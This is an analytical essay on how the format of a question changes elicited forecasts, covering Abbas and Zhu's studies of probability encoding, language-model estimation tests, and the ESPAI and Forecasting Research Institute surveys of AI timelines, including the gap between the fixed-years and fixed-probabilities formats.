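Studies comparing response formats have reached opposite conclusions about which is better. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people compare uncertain quantities either with a probability wheel set to a fixed probability or with fixed values. Using fixed values had a slight but consistent advantage. It produced distributions that were more accurate and precise, and less likely to break the rule that a cumulative probability cannot fall as the value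 rises. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues favour asking for values at fixed probabilities. They recruited 1,147 people online for a series of surveys, five of which asked for forecasts. One question asked for the dollar's value in Russian roubles on a date in 2024. In the fixed-probabilities format, people gave values for probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the other format, they divided 100% among five ranges, such as 80 to 85 roubles. Across all the surveys, the researchers asked 36 questions in both formats.

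The researchers wanted to know which format better identifies skilled forecasters. A useful test should give a person similar scores on different occasions and on different questions.

| Measure of reliability | Fixed probabilities | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Variation in accuracy that scores from the other three surveys explain | 66% | 17% |
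| Consistency among the six questions on a form (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |

A possible reason, suggested by simulations, is that when a quantity ends up about where people expected, almost everyone who divides probability among ranges gets a good score, so scores barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. When it ends up somewhere surprising, only a reckless forecaster who put nearly all the probability on an unlikely range can get a perfect score. When people instead name a value for each probability, their answers can miss by a little or a lot, so they reveal more about skill.

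The fixed-probabilities format also confused more people. Some gave values that fell as the probabilities rose, and others gave values that rose and then fell, like a bell curve. A person who misunderstands the format in every survey will get consistently bad scores, so part of the 0.58 reliability correlation could reflect differences in understanding the question rather than in forecasting skill.

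Abbas and colleagues asked how good a distribution each method yields, while Zhu and colleagues asked how well the scores distinguish between people. An arithmetic test on which everyone gets nearly full marks yields accurate answers but does not identify the best mathematician. The 2008 findings are therefore more useful for surveys meant to produce a group's collective forecast, and the later ones for tournaments meant to identify talented forecasters.

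All these experiments could score their answers because the true values were already known, as with populations and distances, or soon would be, as with an exchange rate. This limits how well the results generalize to long-range forecasts. People estimating Burma's population can recall other countries' populations, and people predicting next month's exchange rate can look at today's. People predicting the date of an invention decades away have few comparable cases to recall, and nobody can yet say which response format makes their answers more accurate.

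### Language models

Answer formats also change the probabilities that language models give. Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested four models on problems whose answers follow from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Answering on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, instead of 0 to 100, raised the average error by about 7 to 11.5 percentage points. In a separate test, the average error was 5.05 points for a single answer, 0.76 when the models worked through the arithmetic first, and 10.51 when they gave five estimates with weights. On problems about combining the success rates of two groups, however, five weighted estimates were more accurate than a single answer. Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that five weighted estimates also led to fewer answers at the extremes of the scale in all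 15 model set-ups examined. Neither paper compares fixed probabilities with fixed values. The effects depend on the model. In a smaller test, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had an average error below half a point in every format.

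## Surveys of AI researchers and of the public

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) provides most of the evidence on whether response mode affects forecasts of events that may be decades away. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 of these researchers. The two broadest questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

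Half the respondents, chosen at random, answered in the fixed-probabilities format, giving the number of years until each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half answered in the fixed-years format, giving the probability that each milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50, because an earlier survey had used 40 by mistake and the researchers kept it for consistency. Each person used the same format throughout.

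Every respondent therefore supplied three points on a cumulative distribution. The survey team fitted a gamma curve, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's points. They then took the mean probability across the curves at each date and found the date at which that mean reached 50%.

A two-parameter curve usually can't pass through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found some poor fits, including a respondent whose 90% chance at 150 years became 99.98% in the fitted curve. But the average hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points.

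### The gap between the formats

In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, respondents in the fixed-years format gave systematically later dates. With both formats combined, the forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey.

In 2023 the combined date moved to 2047, or 24 years away. Respondents who supplied dates put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference between formats was larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The formats don't explain that shift, because Grace and colleagues also found a significant change when they looked only at respondents who supplied dates.

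The raw answers show the gap without any fitted curves. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Drawing straight lines between these points gives a probability for each date in the fixed-years format:

| Years from 2023 | Implied by fixed-probabilities medians | Median fixed-years answer |
|---|---|---|
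| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 50% |

The two groups can be compared at 20 years without interpolation, because the fixed-years group was asked about 20 years and the other group's median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The median answers reach a 50% chance at 20 years in that group and 40 years in the fixed-years group, a little later than the published 17 and 34 years, because the published figures come from averages. The average fixed-years answer was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40 years, and linear interpolation between them gives 50% at about 35 years.

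Answers about a narrower milestone, automating the job of a retail salesperson, were inconsistent in the same way. In the fixed-years format, the median probability for 2043 was 50%, so about half the respondents gave the milestone at least a 50% chance of happening by then. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier as the year by which the chance would reach 50%. If procedure invariance held, the two shares would be about the same.

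### Which explanations fit

The pull toward even odds that Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 can't explain the later median dates, and it would raise the 10-year probability above 23%, not lower it. It also doesn't help if people who supply dates stay too close to their best guess, because correcting that error would spread their dates out and again raise the 10-year probability.

Respondents might also treat the listed years as a hint. If they took the middle date, 20 years, as the most likely time for every milestone, they would give a probability of about 50% that each happens by then. The median answer at 20 years was 50% for retail salespeople, but 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

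Some respondents misunderstood the fixed-years questions. Grace and colleagues removed answers whose probabilities fell over time, and answers that added up to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. People who divide 100% among the three dates, as if each were a separate period, will understate the later probabilities. But the chance of an event in the first ten years is the same on either reading, so this mistake can't explain why the 10-year answer was so low.

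Different starting points would fit the results better. The fixed-years medians reached 10% and 50% at 10 and 40 years, exactly twice as far away as the corresponding fixed-probabilities answers. In the fixed-probabilities format, a person asked for a date may start from today and move forward too little, which brings every date closer. In the fixed-years format, a person asked for a probability may start from zero, because the milestone has not yet happened, and move up too little. The survey results can't be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

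The formats may also differ in how much room they leave for doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. Asking when HLMI will have a 50% chance suggests that it will arrive eventually, so people may answer as though that were certain. Respondents could write "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years, but very few did. The average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which is what four such answers among the 875 respondents would produce. The average for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, which is too low to include any "never" answers.

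People can express doubt that HLMI will ever arrive more easily when asked for a probability by a given year than when asked for a date, because they can lower the probability. Suppose they think there is a 35% chance that HLMI will never arrive, but ignore this when they supply dates. Multiplying the probabilities implied by their dates by 0.65 turns 23%, 50% and 77% into 15%, 33% and 50%, fairly close to the observed 10%, 30% and 50%. However, the 35% is chosen to fit these results. To test the idea, researchers would need to ask separately whether people expect HLMI ever to arrive.

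### Tasks and occupations

Response mode doesn't explain the survey's largest discrepancy. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116, and the gap appears in both response formats. Among respondents who gave dates, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

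The order of these dates is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four particular occupations would be automated, then thought of one that would be among the last and estimated its date too. Thinking about the hardest case could easily have made full automation seem further off.

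In their January 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues added that some people may associate occupations more than tasks with physical work. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the order and wording of the questions independently. Until someone does, the 69-year gap is evidence of inconsistent forecasts but not of a response mode effect.

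### One date from two formats

The 2047 date for HLMI combines answers from both question formats. The average probability of HLMI by that year, 24 years after the survey, was above 50% among people who supplied dates and below 50% among people who supplied probabilities. Averaging everyone's curves gives exactly 50%. Grace and colleagues gave the formats equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

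A third kind of question gives a little more evidence. Grace and colleagues asked how long respondents had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extrapolating from that rate gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance, closer to the fixed-probabilities format's 17 years than to the other format's 34. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up, which would make 19 years too long. But these projections are for separate research areas, and AI may still be unable to do some tasks after most areas have reached human-level performance.

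Adamczewski defends pooling and would also combine HLMI with FAOL. He argues that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and that separate results let them pick the one they like. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. His own pooled estimate, which uses medians instead of averages, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates together instead of a single year.

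The opposing view is that the experts have no definite opinion to report. If people construct their beliefs while answering, as Tversky thought they often do, the two formats may not be imperfect measures of a single underlying distribution. Adamczewski considers this objection rather philosophical. He thinks separate results should be available, but that useful results require aggregation, and that science always combines things that differ in some respects. He also points out that the original researchers pooled the two formats, even though they kept HLMI and FAOL apart, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle should object to their pooling too.

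That last argument could equally support publishing the formats separately. Pooling gives a better forecast if one format gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late, but if both err in the same direction, the average will be worse than the better of the two. Pooling also makes the spread of answers harder to interpret, because some of the apparent disagreement among experts comes from asking them in different ways, as Adamczewski acknowledges. The pooled date is still useful for tracking changes over time, since each survey used the same formats.

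### Percentages and odds

A much larger discrepancy comes from a survey of the public attached to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of global catastrophes. When college graduates gave the risk of human extinction as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When others read examples of rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, so the first figure is about 750,000 times the second.

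The result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from response mode, because the form of answer changed from percentages to "1 in X" and examples were added at the same time. One example put the chance of being killed by lightning at 1 in 300,000. Such examples might have lowered the answers even if people had still given percentages, by suggesting what size of number the researchers had in mind. The "1 in X" form might also have lowered the answers without any examples, since it makes very small probabilities easier to express. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with each form of answer used both with and without the examples.

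The finding matters for ESPAI because its respondents also gave a median extinction risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She argues that a person who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and she thinks it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny risks. She knows of only one study that has found such an extreme effect, and says that answers given after the examples might be no more reliable than the usual ones. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI, and had probably come across other rare events in doing so, gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

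Grace's point about whole numbers is a good reply to the idea that people were rounding up a tiny probability they already had in mind. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that they had no particular number in mind until someone asked. The comparison with people who had thought more is also weak, because worry about AI may be what led them to think about it. The survey's extinction questions varied in wording but all asked for percentages, so the similarity of the answers can't show whether researchers would give the same answers as odds.

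### Newer forecasts and milestones reached

The 2023 dates are what researchers expected before three years of rapid progress. In October 2025 Grace described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, for a different milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. HLMI also covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so forecasts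 for the two milestones are not directly comparable.

The panel answered separate questions about whether the milestone would arrive and when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Quoted alone, these years make the forecasts seem earlier than they are. If the experts' chance of arrival is 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 is 50% assuming it happens, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts' conditional probability reached 75% in 2065, or 60% overall, so their overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians of separate answers.

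One of the milestones in the 2023 survey has already been reached. The survey asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast in the preprint by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of this by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

Within three years, AI did something close to the task in the survey. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system proved that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, and the company released a computer-checked version of the proof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI set the system on all six Millennium problems then open, with up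 to 10,000 agents working for about 88 hours.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. After several independent programs had checked the proof, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. This result fits the wording less well because Alpöge guided the search (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

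If the usual gap between formats held for this question, people who gave dates came closer than people who gave probabilities. But an event that arrives earlier than nearly everyone expected will always favour the format that produces earlier dates. A respondent who wrote "next year" for every milestone would have done better still on this one. Both groups' forecasts were probably far too late. For example, if one group had said 18 years and the other 36, even the closer group would have been off by about 15 years.

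Checking only the milestones reached so far also biases the comparison. Any milestone from the 2023 survey reached by 2026 took three years or less, and such milestones tend to favour forecasts of earlier dates. Any that take 40 years will favour forecasts of later dates, but nobody can count them yet.

A fairer test will be possible in 2033, when the survey's 10-year probabilities can be checked for all 39 tasks, including those that AI still can't do. Suppose the fixed-years answers average 10% and the fixed-probabilities answers imply 23%, as they did for HLMI. Measured by squared error, the higher figure will be more accurate if more than about 17% of the tasks have become feasible, and the lower figure otherwise. The tasks would provide less evidence than 39 independent ones, because one general advance in AI could make many of them feasible at around the same time.

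The date of the survey matters as well as the format. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts put this at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This milestone was easier to reach than the one in ESPAI because it allowed for human collaboration, but many of these experts expected a solution well before 2050 even though they answered in probabilities.
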